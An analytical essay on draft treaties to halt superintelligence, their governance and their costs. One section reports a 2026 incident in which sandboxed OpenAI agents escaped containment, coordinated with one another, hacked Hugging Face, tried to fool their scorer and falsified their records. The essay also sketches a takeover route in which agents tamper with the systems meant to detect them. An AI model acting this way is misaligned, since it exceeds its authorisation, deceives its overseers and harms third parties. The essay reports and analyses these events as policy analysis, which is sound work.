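The American and Chinese leaders would begin with a joint declaration that rules out certain uses of AI. In it, they would promise not to be the first to launch AI-driven cyberattacks on critical infrastructure such as power grids and hospitals. Both countries would start tracking chips and research. Next, they would set up secure channels between senior officials, exchange confidential yearly reports on their most important AI systems and data centres, and notify each other before large training runs. They would then negotiate binding limits and test ways of checking them. The full treaty would follow as the fourth stage. In the fifth, the world would work on alignment and on the social effects of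 superintelligence, and in the sixth it would build superintelligence safely.

The first two stages require little of either country, and neither slows AI development. The difficult step is for both countries to stop training frontier models. Two years of exchanging reports would make that easier to verify but wouldn't give either country a reason to do it. MIRI expects the reason to come from elsewhere, perhaps a near miss, public pressure or policymakers who better understand the danger.

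A gradual path also takes time, and Scher and colleagues themselves warn that verification gets harder as capabilities advance. An earlier version of the draft, *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, is on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI. That version advised against taking smaller steps first, on the grounds that the situation was already out of hand, so the staged path looks like a concession to politics.

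### What would end the halt

None of the treaty's fifteen articles states when the halt should end. The conditions mentioned earlier are in the paper that accompanies the treaty. Scher and colleagues add that there should be an established consensus on which alignment methods work, and that leaders may also want progress on unemployment or the concentration of power. They leave the details open. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, finds it unclear in general which conditions should be met before such an agreement relaxes its limits.

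Critics who would rather continue development under strict control argue that the draft has no exit plan. They also fear that its research restrictions would slow the alignment work that could justify ending the halt. Defenders reply that the council can change the rules whenever developers produce convincing evidence of safety, and that the people in charge then will be better able to judge that evidence than anyone writing a treaty today.

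The reply is right that a treaty should not fix scientific criteria decades in advance, but it offers only a procedure instead of the standard the critics want. Without a standard, either power could use its veto to prolong the halt for other reasons, perhaps because it was behind in AI. The treaty could at least require the council to consider specified kinds of evidence and publish its reasons.

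### Two other designs

An earlier draft has such a standard, though a vague one. Miotti (2023), in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, would let an international agency lift the cap if it had "compelling evidence" that it could build and deploy human-level AI and superintelligence safely. The agency would do its own research on how to control such systems. But it would not exist when the treaty took effect, and the parties would only promise to negotiate in good faith to create it, much as the members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty promised to negotiate on disarmament. Until then they would meet at least once a year in Geneva to review the cap, but the draft has no rule for how they would vote.

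Miotti's draft sets the same cap as MIRI's, 10²⁴ FLOP, but forbids possessing or using systems above it as well as training them, so it would have taken GPT-4 off the market. MIRI's draft leaves existing models in use, which makes it easier to accept but also leaves more to monitor. Miotti would prohibit AGI as well as superintelligence. His treaty would enter into force 60 days after a second state ratified it, and members could leave on six months' notice. Two countries without large data centres could therefore bring it into force, but it would have little effect until the leading AI countries joined.

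Andrea Miotti worked at Conjecture, an AI company, when he wrote that draft. He now runs ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns against superintelligence, and in June 2026 he set out a looser design in an essay for Persuasion. The United States would first ban superintelligence at home and make it national policy to prevent its development anywhere. It would then seek an international agreement in which each country enforced the ban on its own territory and members checked one another's compliance. Members could use export controls, sanctions and shared intelligence against non-members. Miotti leaves open whether this would be one treaty or a set of bilateral ones, and he proposes no council, agency or numerical limit.

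| Design | What it forbids | Who governs | How states join |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | Superintelligence, training above a cap, some research, large unmonitored chip clusters | The United States and China, by unanimity | No article on joining; the two powers start and others follow |
| Miotti | AGI and superintelligence; developing, possessing or using any system above a cap | A yearly conference, and later an agency | Open to all; in force after two ratifications |
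| ControlAI, 2026 | Superintelligence | Each national government | A US ban first, then an agreement with others |

ControlAI's design is the easiest to start, since Congress could pass a ban without waiting for China. It would also be the easiest to evade, because if each country wrote its own definition of superintelligence, a project illegal in the United States might be legal elsewhere. The members would have no common body to decide whether such a project was allowed.

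### The Netherlands under a council of two

A council of two acts quickly and reflects who leads in AI, but every other member has to obey rules it cannot vote on. The Netherlands, home of ASML, would be one of those members.

Under Article VI of MIRI's draft, any sale of equipment for making AI chips, even between members, needs the council's unanimous consent. China could therefore block a Dutch sale to Taiwan or the United States, and the United States could block one to China. Today the Dutch government makes these decisions, under pressure from Washington. A Dutch university that wanted to train a medium-sized model would need written approval from both an American and a Chinese inspector on site.

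If the Dutch thought this unfair, they could complain, but the council would rule on the complaint. They could ask for an inspection in the United States or China, but that country could veto it. The council might invite them to a discussion, but they would have no vote. They could also withdraw, but they would have to surrender their large chip clusters and probably much of their advanced chip-making equipment.

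This is consistent with the principle that a treaty binds only states that consent to it, because the Dutch would accept the whole procedure, including later amendments, when they joined. If they stayed out, they would lose access to chips and might face sanctions. As members, they could keep using existing AI, would pay nothing towards the regular budget and would gain a limit on what both superpowers could build.

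Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?* that no country would refuse to join if it understood the threat. That might give the Dutch a reason to want a ban, but not a reason to trust the United States and China to run it. The unanimity requirement protects the Dutch if only one of the two wants to loosen the rules. If both do, they could raise the training limit for a joint project, and no other member could stop them.

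The earlier version of the draft on If Anyone Builds It gave other countries much more say. Its council had fifteen seats, five for the permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten for elected members. It decided most questions by majority, without vetoes. A separate conference set overall policy, with one vote for each party. The Netherlands could have stood for election to the council. But eight council members could have raised the training limit against the votes of both the United States and China, and neither country is likely to accept that risk.

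Scher and colleagues moved to the smaller council so that fewer governments would have to agree to change the rules. They allow for more members later, such as states with particular leverage over AI development. The Netherlands would be an obvious candidate. But as long as the council decides unanimously, each new member could veto tightening the limits or ending the halt.

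## The argument for a ban, premise by premise

A government would accept a treaty as demanding as MIRI's only if it believed several things at once. As an argument, they run like this:

1. Developers may build superintelligence within years.
2. Nobody now knows how to keep it under control.
3. Losing control of it could be irreversible and could kill everyone.
4. No company or country can remove the risk by stopping alone.
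5. No less drastic measure brings the risk low enough.

Therefore states should jointly forbid it.

Scher and colleagues rely on all five claims. Andrea Miotti of ControlAI made much the same case in a June 2026 essay in the online magazine Persuasion.

### How soon

METR, a Californian non-profit that tests AI systems, measures progress by the length of the tasks a model can finish. A model's 50% time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) puts it at about three and a half minutes for GPT-4, released in 2023, and about three and a half hours for GPT-5, released in 2025. For Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, tested in March 2026, it was at least 16 hours, and METR's current tasks cannot reliably measure anything longer. Anthropic says in *When AI builds itself* (2026) that the horizon doubles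 roughly every four months. At that rate, it would grow from 16 hours to a working month of 170 hours in about 14 months.

A machine that can work alone for a month falls short of superintelligence, but it might help build one by automating AI research. Scher and colleagues argue that once AI research is automated, AI systems might produce substantially superhuman successors within months or a few years. They cite independent experts whose median dates for that automation range from 2028 to 2033. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. People supervised that work, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings behind these figures.

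Many forecasters still expect the process to take decades. The Forecasting Research Institute (2026), in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, asked a panel when AGI would arrive, defining it as AI better than a top-10% professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave AGI an 80% chance of arriving before 2100 and, if it did, expected it around 2050. That implies roughly a 40% chance by 2050, and superintelligence would presumably come later. There is also some direct evidence that AI systems are worse at research than at the engineering it involves. Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents two unpublished research questions. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had originally worked on the questions rejected both results.

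Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio for work on neural networks, does not think language models will lead to human-level intelligence. In a reply to Miotti that Persuasion published in July 2026, a critic goes further and disputes that intelligence is a single measurable quantity in which machines could overtake people. He points out that passing the bar exam does not make an AI system a competent lawyer. He also expects self-improvement to level off, as nearly all real processes do.

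He is right about exams, but the argument for a ban depends on AI systems being able to do particular things, such as break into computers or design better AI, not on a single scale of intelligence. For his objection about progress levelling off to hold, it would have to level off below the point at which people lose control, and he gives no reason to expect that.

The long forecasts are a more serious objection, though the Forecasting Research Institute itself says that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. The premise is also only that developers *may* succeed within years, which a median date of 2050 doesn't rule out, but I would not put it more strongly than that.

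The expected arrival date of superintelligence still matters for policy. If it is 25 years away, a treaty that halts frontier training now gives up a great deal for protection that could have come later. The blogger Scott Alexander, in *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident*, replies that people can always argue for waiting another year, and that coordinating a slowdown takes so long that governments should begin well before they need one. This is a good reason to negotiate early but a weaker reason to halt training early.

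### What happened at Hugging Face

Until July 2026, most evidence that developers cannot control their models came from laboratory tests. That month, an attack on a real company added to it. OpenAI was using a benchmark called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could hack. Each task gives an agent software with a particular security flaw, which the agent must exploit to retrieve a hidden string of characters called the "flag". OpenAI ran the agents with reduced safeguards in isolated virtual computers called sandboxes, and intended them to have no access to the internet or to one another.

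The agents could, however, reach Artifactory, an internal service from which they downloaded software packages. On 8 July an agent stuck on an impossible task used it to leave a request for help, which other agents found. According to Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents eventually used this message board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. Two of these investigators work at METR and the third at Redwood Research, another AI safety non-profit. Some agents got onto the internet through Artifactory and found login credentials for Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data. Around 700 agents joined an attack on the platform. By 12 July they had administrator-level access to several of its computer clusters, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face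 incident and the road ahead* (2026). They then took control of one of OpenAI's own research clusters. OpenAI's security staff noticed on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face disclosed the break-in.

Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face hoped to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. They did not need to steal the answers, because within hours they had found a way to work out the flag for any task. But they thought the scorer would also read the record of their work and fail them for not using the intended flaw. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check how an agent had obtained the flag, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

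Wijk and colleagues also found agents that risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group. Others tried to falsify the record. In about 7% of the transcripts the investigators examined, an agent made it look as if it had run one command when it had run another. These attempts were small, fairly obvious and aimed at the scorer, and the agents seldom seemed to be trying to deceive people.

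### Uncontrollable AI or bad engineering?

Yann LeCun has "zero concerns" about human extinction. In *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026), he says that the agents were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do" and that the sandboxes were "leaky and horribly designed". He calls such incidents totally preventable. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent likewise holds OpenAI's management responsible.

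There is considerable support for this view. Agents had been leaving one another notes in Artifactory since May, and an OpenAI team noticed that month. A monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity on 27 June, but OpenAI let the run continue, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* (2026). After a crash in early July, the company rebuilt the service and carried on. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) lists this among several signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. According to a New York Times report relayed in Marcus's *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (2026), two employees had told executives months earlier that nobody was monitoring the models properly during tests, and were told that the tests had to go ahead as fast as possible. An outside researcher told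 Scientific American that OpenAI should probably have air-gapped the test, meaning run it with no connection to other networks.

Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a former safety engineer at OpenAI, told PBS's *What Really Happened When OpenAI Bots Escaped a Cybersecurity Test?* (2026) that talk of machines going rogue distracts from the real problem. The conservative site Townhall's *New Report Alleges That OpenAI’s Rogue-AI Attack Was Actually a Human Failure* (2026) draws the same conclusion from an article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, and adds that the 1,200 agents were really one model run 1,200 times. That is nearly right, since an unreleased model accounted for about 95% of the activity and OpenAI's public model GPT-5.6 Sol for the other 5%. But it isn't very reassuring, because developers would deploy copies of one model in practice, and these copies cooperated without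 anyone telling them to.

A more dismissive reading is that OpenAI was advertising. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, called the affair "primarily a public-relations story" in Hindustan Times' *‘Primarily a PR story’*, on the theory that calling a product dangerous implies that it is powerful. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* rejects the idea, noting that OpenAI's models hacked a partner of the company and OpenAI did not notice for days. Although companies do exaggerate, they seldom try to promote themselves by showing that they cannot secure their own networks.

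LeCun is very probably right that better isolation would have kept these agents away from Hugging Face, but he is wrong that they did what OpenAI had asked. OpenAI had asked them to exploit a given program through a given flaw. One agent reasoned that attacking Hugging Face was "arguably unauthorized" but continued because of the goal, and Wijk and colleagues conclude that agents generally understood the attack was out of scope. The agents were pursuing a passing score, which their training had rewarded. OpenAI found that attempts to probe its infrastructure had become more common and had earned rewards during one training run that contributed to the unreleased model. This gap between what developers reward and what they intend is a simple form of the alignment problem.

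OpenAI says the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure can fall more than a hundredfold when they run with the instructions and software of the public ChatGPT. That is a large improvement, but developers run models an enormous number of times. If the rate fell from one run in a hundred to one in ten thousand, a million runs a day would still produce a hundred attempts. Helen Toner (2026), a former OpenAI board member, writes that developers had long expected an incident like this and that the best of them still do not know how to prevent one.

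Anthropic disclosed in July that its models had breached three organisations during tests it had misconfigured, according to Anadolu Agency. This suggests that unusual carelessness at OpenAI does not explain the problem. After a further report in October, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist sceptical of AI companies' claims, concluded in *We must recall open-ended AI agents with internet access from the market* (2026) that nobody can trust the present generation of agents. In his earlier *OpenAI’s disconcerting hack of HuggingFace*, he had taken some comfort from the fact that the agents were only trying to cheat on a test and had set themselves no grand goal.

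The investigation cannot settle the engineering question. OpenAI asked the investigators to look only at events between 7 and 13 July, as Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports, and could redact non-public information. The agreed scope excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, according to Greenblatt's (2026) summary of the full report.

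I think the incident is good evidence that present training does not reliably produce agents that stay within their instructions, and that at least one leading company did not take precautions it knew about. It doesn't show that alignment is impossible. It also doesn't directly show what a superintelligence would do, because these agents were clumsy and got in each other's way. It does make containment look like a poor long-term answer, because the agents found previously unknown flaws in commercial software that professionals maintain. An air gap might have held them, but a useful AI system has to be connected to something, and a superintelligence would be better than the people containing it at finding a way out through that connection.

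The July reply in Persuasion is more optimistic because users can now read a chatbot's reasoning as it works. The investigators learned the agents' goals this way, but only after the attack. During it, nobody at OpenAI was reading the reasoning closely enough to stop it.

### From losing control to extinction

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a superintelligence built with anything like current techniques would cause human extinction. In Scher and colleagues' summary of the reasoning, developers cannot set a system's goals directly, so those goals will probably differ from the ones they wanted. A sufficiently capable system could then take control from humans permanently. It might kill people deliberately, for example to stop them from building a rival AI, or as a side effect of pursuing a goal that does not include their survival. The hardest alignment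 problems would appear only in systems already powerful enough to do this, so developers would not survive the first serious failure to learn from it.

The argument depends mostly on its last step. Engineers normally make dangerous machines safe by fixing them after accidents. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that this method works for every failure except one that nobody survives. Their argument is much weaker if warning signs reliably appear while people can still respond. The attack on Hugging Face fits either view. It was a warning that people survived, but OpenAI had ignored several smaller ones.

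Many readers find it hardest to believe that an AI system could get from a server to power over humanity. Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR investigators, sketches a route in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026). In her scenario, agents secretly establish themselves inside an AI company and tamper with the systems meant to detect them. They recruit newer models as the company trains them. The company hands more and more of its work to these models, until they control how it develops AI. By then governments and armies may depend on its products. Cotra thinks frontier agents will probably be *able* to take the first step within six months of her August article. She also writes that the incident feels "more than 50% of the way" from the cheating that models did six months earlier to a takeover.

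That percentage is a personal impression, and there is no scale to check it against. Cotra's route also requires people to miss the problem at every stage. OpenAI took eleven days to notice agents that were hardly trying to hide, which is bad, but it did notice. She answers that agents that cared about fooling humans could have hidden much better, though she doesn't claim to know that they will.

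The July reply in Persuasion calls the entire scenario a science-fiction trope. Its author finds it preposterous that AI systems would develop their own goals and decide to exterminate humanity. He suggests that the scenario sounds much more plausible with "save humanity" in place of "destroy humanity." AI might help someone design a deadly virus, but it might also help produce a universal vaccine or deal with an asteroid or a collapsing food supply.

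A story's familiarity from films is not evidence for or against it. Yudkowsky and Soares's argument requires only a system that pursues a badly specified goal too effectively, not one that develops hatred or ambition. The agents at OpenAI did acquire new goals in a modest sense, when some stopped working on their assigned tasks and began gathering access and credentials for the "swarm". The substitution argument is still better than it first appears, because it shows that a ban might leave people exposed to other disasters. Anyone who counts the extinction risks of building superintelligence also has to count those of banning it. The argument does not show that a superintelligence would be safe, since a vaccine helps only if people still control the system that designs it.

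### What the experts' numbers are worth

Campaigners often quote probabilities. Scher and colleagues collect the first three below, and LeCun gave his view to Forlini.

| Who | Estimate | Of what |
|---|---|---|
| 38% of respondents at top AI conferences, 2023 | At least 10% | An "extremely bad" outcome, such as human extinction, if AI comes to outperform humans at all tasks |
| Yoshua Bengio, 2023 | 20% | AI turning out catastrophic |
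| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic | 10–25% | Something going catastrophically wrong for human civilisation |
| Yann LeCun, 2026 | Not worried "at all" | AI wiping out humanity |

The estimates are about different events. A civilisation can survive a catastrophe, and "extremely bad" covers outcomes short of extinction. The survey is also less alarming than it sounds, because 38% of respondents put the chance at 10% or more and the other 62% put it lower. It dates from 2023, before today's agents existed. Knowing how to build a neural network does not make someone good at forecasting its effects, and there are no past cases of superintelligence from which to calculate a rate. People who run AI companies also have an interest in the answer, though it is hard to say whether this leads them to overstate or understate the risk.

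Most important for a treaty, the survey figure assumes that superhuman AI arrives. Suppose someone gives a 50% chance that superintelligence arrives within 15 years, a 40% chance that people then lose control of it, and a 50% chance that this kills everyone. The overall risk over those 15 years is

0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.10, or 10%.

Someone who agrees about everything except timing, and puts the chance of superintelligence in that period at 10%, arrives at a risk of 2%. Two people can therefore estimate very different risks even if they agree on how dangerous a superintelligence would be.

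I don't think these numbers can establish that the risk is 10% rather than 2% or 30%, but they do show that serious worry is common among people who know the technology, including some who are building it. Official bodies share some of this worry. Lord Hunt's *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research* (2026) cites a warning from Britain's AI Security Institute that the worst case is a "catastrophic, irreversible loss of control". The warning he quotes gives no probability for this outcome.

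### Why stopping alone is not enough

Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States halted alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both halted but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, they estimate that the next developer would catch up in perhaps a couple of years. Companies face the same problem. Hunt reports that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has said he would advocate a pause if other companies and countries joined. Elon Musk has indicated that he takes part in AI development because others would build superintelligence without him. Miotti adds that solving alignment would not remove the problem, because nothing would make a less careful company use the solution.

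Six months is the estimated time needed to reach today's frontier, and Scher and colleagues say the remaining distance to superintelligence is unclear. If Chinese developers kept up their present pace, an American halt would delay superintelligence by the same six months whether it was two years away or ten. But followers partly learn from leaders, by copying published methods and by training on the output of the best models. Without a leader they might slow down, which would make the delay longer. Stolen weights would make it shorter. The six-month estimate is plausible, but a government should not treat it as a measurement when making plans.

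The premise that no country can remove the risk alone also doesn't imply, as people sometimes assume, that each should wait for the others. Miotti would start with an American ban, and a country that had already stopped developing superintelligence might be more convincing when it asked others to stop. Whether they would follow or take advantage depends on the rivalry between states.

Security expert Bruce Schneier accepts that rules must be global, but writes in *The OpenAI Hack Shows the Genie Is Out of the Bottle* (2026) that a global rule "feels like an impossible prospect". He would turn policy towards defence instead. Because many actors could build dangerous AI, a treaty is both necessary and hard to get.

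### The rivals a ban has to beat

An argument for almost any serious regulation could start from the danger of superintelligence, so showing that danger is not enough to justify a ban. Scher and colleagues name four rival approaches, and a fifth, pacing, gained support during 2026.

Governments could license AI developers and regulate them tightly. The July reply in Persuasion favours something like this, with government standards and independent experts who test and approve the more powerful systems. Scher and colleagues object that regulators don't know how to align a superintelligence any more than companies do. This objection is strong if the regulator has to approve some systems. But a regulator who refuses every licence until a developer proves its system safe has in effect imposed a conditional ban. The underlying disagreement is over who must prove what, and whether a government would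 keep refusing when a company said it was ready.

Governments could also give defenders early access to strong AI, so they can repair software and prepare vaccines before attackers are ready. This would help against criminals and systems like the ones that attacked Hugging Face, but it is much less clear that it would help against a system smarter than all the defenders.

A single international project would remove the race between countries and the resulting pressure to cut corners, but its scientists would still have to solve alignment. The opposite strategy is for one country to race ahead while slowing its opponents, then use its lead to work on safety. That country would have to stop and let its lead shrink when continuing would be most tempting, and the strategy wouldn't help if it never found a solution.

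Pacing is the alternative to a ban that is hardest to dismiss. Miotti, in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, wrote in September that slowing down "would do nothing to mitigate the extinction threat". I think this is too strong, and it is hard to reconcile with his earlier argument that capabilities are outpacing research into control. If that gap is the problem, slowing capabilities narrows it. He would be right if alignment were so hard that no realistic slowdown gave researchers enough time, or if a slowdown had no stopping point, so that developers reached superintelligence later but knew no more about controlling it.

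The fifth premise depends heavily on the second. If control is mainly a matter of competent engineering, as LeCun believes, then air gaps, audits and liability could provide most of the protection needed, and a ban would be excessive. If it is an unsolved scientific problem, rules that let development continue towards superintelligence look inadequate. The attack on Hugging Face supports both views for today's models. For a superintelligence I find the second more convincing, but that is a judgement about a system nobody has seen. Even if I am right, it does not follow that capping training compute at a 2025 level is the least drastic measure that would work.

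### From a 10% risk to a ban

Scher and colleagues write that even a 10% chance of extinction is unacceptable, and point out that the nuclear industry takes strict precautions against accidents that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill millions of times fewer people. Few people would disagree, but it doesn't follow that states should adopt a ban. If every available option carried some risk of extinction, a government couldn't choose between them by calling one unacceptable.

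Let *p* be the probability of catastrophe without a ban and *q* the probability with one. Let *L* be the loss if catastrophe happens, and *C* the cost of the ban in the same units. A ban is better than doing nothing only if

(*p* − *q*) × *L* > *C*.

The 10% figure supplies *p* but not *q*, which depends on whether states comply, whether secret projects are more or less careful than the open ones they replace, and whether anyone solves alignment in the time gained. If a ban only postponed the same danger, *q* would be close to *p*. If careful countries obeyed and a reckless one did not, *q* could even be higher than *p*.

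The ban must also beat its rivals. If one of them leaves a risk *r* at a cost *K*, the ban is the better choice only if

(*r* − *q*) × *L* > *C* − *K*.

Suppose a ban would reduce the risk from 10% to 4%, and strict licensing would reduce it to 5%. The ban removes six percentage points of risk compared with doing nothing, but only one point more than licensing does. It is then better than licensing only if that one point outweighs all of its additional drawbacks.

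Supporters can answer that *L* is so large that a one-point difference in risk is enough to justify a ban. One percentage point of risk to eight billion people is an expected loss of 80 million lives, before counting anyone not yet born. This would be a strong answer if the estimates were reliable to within a point, but they are not. And if a ban raised the risk by one point, by driving work into secret or by delaying protection against a pandemic, the same calculation would count equally against it.

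Scher and colleagues accept that their treaty has drawbacks. It would mean forgoing useful AI and giving up the American lead, open some new routes to authoritarian control, risk leaks of sensitive information through inspections, and hurt industry and financial markets. They judge these preferable to a race. They also say that bans are not usually the best way to deal with a dangerous technology. Their example is the nuclear industry, where regulators set strict limits and let reactors run because engineers knew how to meet those limits.

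## What a ban would cost, and the alternatives its critics prefer

The loss of useful AI may be the largest drawback that Scher and colleagues accept in their treaty, because it could include the loss of cures for most diseases. About 170,000 people die every day. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) argues that building superintelligence is more like a risky operation on a patient who will otherwise die of heart disease than like Russian roulette. On this view, a government that bans superintelligence also risks people's lives.

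### Deaths during a delay

Bostrom starts with a choice between launching a superintelligence now and never launching one. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. He assumes that a successful launch would hold everyone's yearly risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If the launch has a probability *x* of killing everyone, it raises life expectancy when

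(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

that is, when *x* is below about 97%. The figure is so high mainly because Bostrom assumes that superintelligence would cure ageing. If it added only 20 years to the average life, the highest acceptable risk would be 33%. Wealth enters the calculation as quality of life. If life after the launch were twice as good, the two limits would rise to about 99% and 67%.

A government could also wait while researchers make the launch safer. In Bostrom's timing model, people die at a yearly rate *m*₀ = 1/40 before the launch and *m*₁ = 1/1,400 after a successful one. The risk that the launch kills everyone starts at *p*₀ and shrinks by a fixed percentage each year, so that after *t* years it is *p*₀ × e^(−*rt*). A fall of 10% a year corresponds to *r* ≈ 0.105. The wait that gives people alive today the most expected years of life is

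*t* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*₀(*m*₀ + *r*) ÷ (*m*₀ − *m*₁)],

or zero if the formula gives a negative number. These are some of the results in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*:

| Yearly fall in risk | Starting risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now |
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 14.3 years |
| 10% | Launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
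| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |

Long waits are best only when the starting risk is high and safety improves slowly but steadily. The formula also implies that waiting should stop once the risk has fallen to (*m*₀ − *m*₁) ÷ (*m*₀ + *r*), which is about 19% if safety improves by 10% a year. A government that followed the model would knowingly launch a system with that chance of killing everyone, because another year of waiting would lose more expected life than it saved.

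These results are sensitive to the assumptions. The model's constant death rate of 1 in 40 a year would mean 200 million deaths a year in a population of eight billion, but about 170,000 people die each day, or 62 million a year. Most people are young and unlikely to die soon, so fewer people would die during a short delay than the model implies. With a death rate of 1% a year, which is more accurate for the next decade, the eight-month wait in the table becomes about nine years. If superintelligence added only 20 years of life, the wait would become about eleven years. Bostrom himself shows that waits grow when people value later years less. At a discount rate of 3% a year, the best choice with a 50% starting risk and 1% yearly progress changes from launching now to waiting 29 years.

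Bostrom counts only people alive now and leaves future generations for later work. He notes that his 2003 paper showed that very long delays can be best if future people count and the delay makes extinction less likely. For future people, the main downside of waiting is the chance that something else ends humanity first. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, weighs that chance against the risk of deploying AGI. He was surprised how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity, and he warns that people who care mainly about their own survival should accept more risk.

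A small change to Bostrom's model lengthens the best wait before launch from eight months to about 29 years. The changed version counts only humanity's survival, and assumes that other dangers carry a 0.1% yearly chance of extinction and that the launch risk starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year. The launch then happens at a risk of just under 1%. If other dangers carried a 1% yearly chance of extinction, the best wait would be about eight years. Nobody knows the true yearly chance, so the weight a government gives to future people does not settle the launch date, but it does rule out launching at a risk of 19%.

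In *Full speed ahead*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Haggstrom reads Bostrom's paper as an argument for accelerationism, which Haggstrom finds abhorrent in present circumstances. That is only half of Bostrom's advice, which is to move quickly to AGI and then pause, usually for months or a few years, before deploying it widely. Bostrom would pause at that point because researchers would learn most about safety once they could study the real system. He also says that his analysis does not support any particular policy by itself.

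Scher and colleagues think a pause at that point would come too late. Dangerous capabilities are hard to predict, so developers could pass the point where they meant to stop. Once a dangerous model existed, governments would have to control the chips that could run it as well as those that could train it, which would require more intrusive inspections. Bostrom's plan therefore depends on developers being able to contain an AGI while they study it, which is a large assumption after the attack on Hugging Face.

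Some medical progress would continue during a halt. Rodriguez, in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own*, points out that people could keep using today's models, which they have barely begun to exploit. MIRI's draft would also allow drug discovery. In Bostrom's own example, if medicine without AGI were about to cut age-related decline by 90%, a 50-year wait would carry the same risk of death as waiting less than ten years does now. The number of lives lost to a halt depends on how much of the medicine people hope to get from superintelligence could come from narrower systems.

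### Who would control the controllers

To enforce a halt, governments would have to know where the chips are, what they are computing and what researchers are working on. Bostrom lists a shift towards totalitarian rule among the ways a pause could backfire. Scher and colleagues concede that governments could abuse their plan's centralised data centres, monitoring of training runs and tracking of researchers. A government might, for example, classify a critic's work as prohibited research.

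Scher and colleagues answer that the present course is worse. If a company built a superintelligence and managed to align it, between one and ten people might control unrivalled economic and military power. The United States already conducts extensive surveillance and restricts the publication of nuclear research, so many of the powers the treaty needs are not new. Scher and colleagues would define any new powers narrowly, make their use transparent and put them under multilateral control. They also estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do the AI research the treaty would restrict, so few people would need watching at first.

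This is a good argument against an unregulated race but a weaker one against licensing, which could also stop a company from seizing such power and would require less surveillance. It also doesn't address what happens after the halt. If a globally monitored project then built superintelligence, as Scher and colleagues suggest, the governments in charge of it would hold the power that the ban had kept from companies.

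An international ban with effective verification could avoid one risk of a national moratorium. Bostrom expects that a government acting alone might exempt national security work, which would move AI development into the military and away from public oversight.

### What piles up during a halt

A ban on large training runs does not by itself stop engineers from designing better chips or researchers from finding better algorithms. When the ban ended, developers could apply years of improvements at once. Bostrom fears that the resulting jump would be more dangerous than steady progress, partly because society would have had no experience with the systems in between. In the worst case, the ban would last until ordinary computers could run a superintelligence, and then nobody could govern it.

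The size of the jump depends on what the ban covers. If algorithms kept improving threefold a year, the same chips would be about 59,000 times as effective for training after ten years. If research restrictions slowed the improvement to 1.5 times a year, the chips would be about 58 times as effective. Neither figure includes gains from additional chips.

Scher and colleagues would restrict research partly for this reason. They admit that doing so is "normally a bad idea", and that the restrictions may have to be fairly broad within AI even if they hardly affect other fields. They also concede that their treaty would let existing chips keep running today's models, so a country that abandoned the treaty might be able to build a superintelligence before others could stop it. If governments scrapped the chips and the factories that make them, rebuilding might take a decade or more. They chose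 the milder version to preserve the benefits of existing AI and make the treaty more acceptable, but say they may not have found the best balance.

A planned end to the halt is easier to manage than a collapse of the treaty. Governments could raise the training cap in small steps and test the models at each one. If the treaty broke down in a crisis, countries would have strong reason to use everything they had saved up. Stricter controls would limit how much they could save up, but would also give governments more of the power that critics fear.

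### A temporary ban that never ends

Bostrom gives two reasons why each generation of leaders might extend a pause. First, people give far more weight to immediate dangers than to distant ones. He compares such people to a swimmer who has decided to go in but keeps putting it off because the water is cold. Second, if the people in charge are always young and healthy enough to benefit from waiting, each new group will have the same reason to extend the pause.

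Competition usually prevents this kind of delay. When a leading company pauses on its own, the pause ends once a rival catches up. A tightly enforced global ban would leave no rival, so Bostrom thinks an international ban carries the greatest risk of becoming permanent. Sanders and Casar want a permanent ban, but most other advocates want superintelligence eventually. Bostrom thinks even Yudkowsky and Soares do, and notes that they suggest genetically engineering a team of exceptionally intelligent people to guide the transition.

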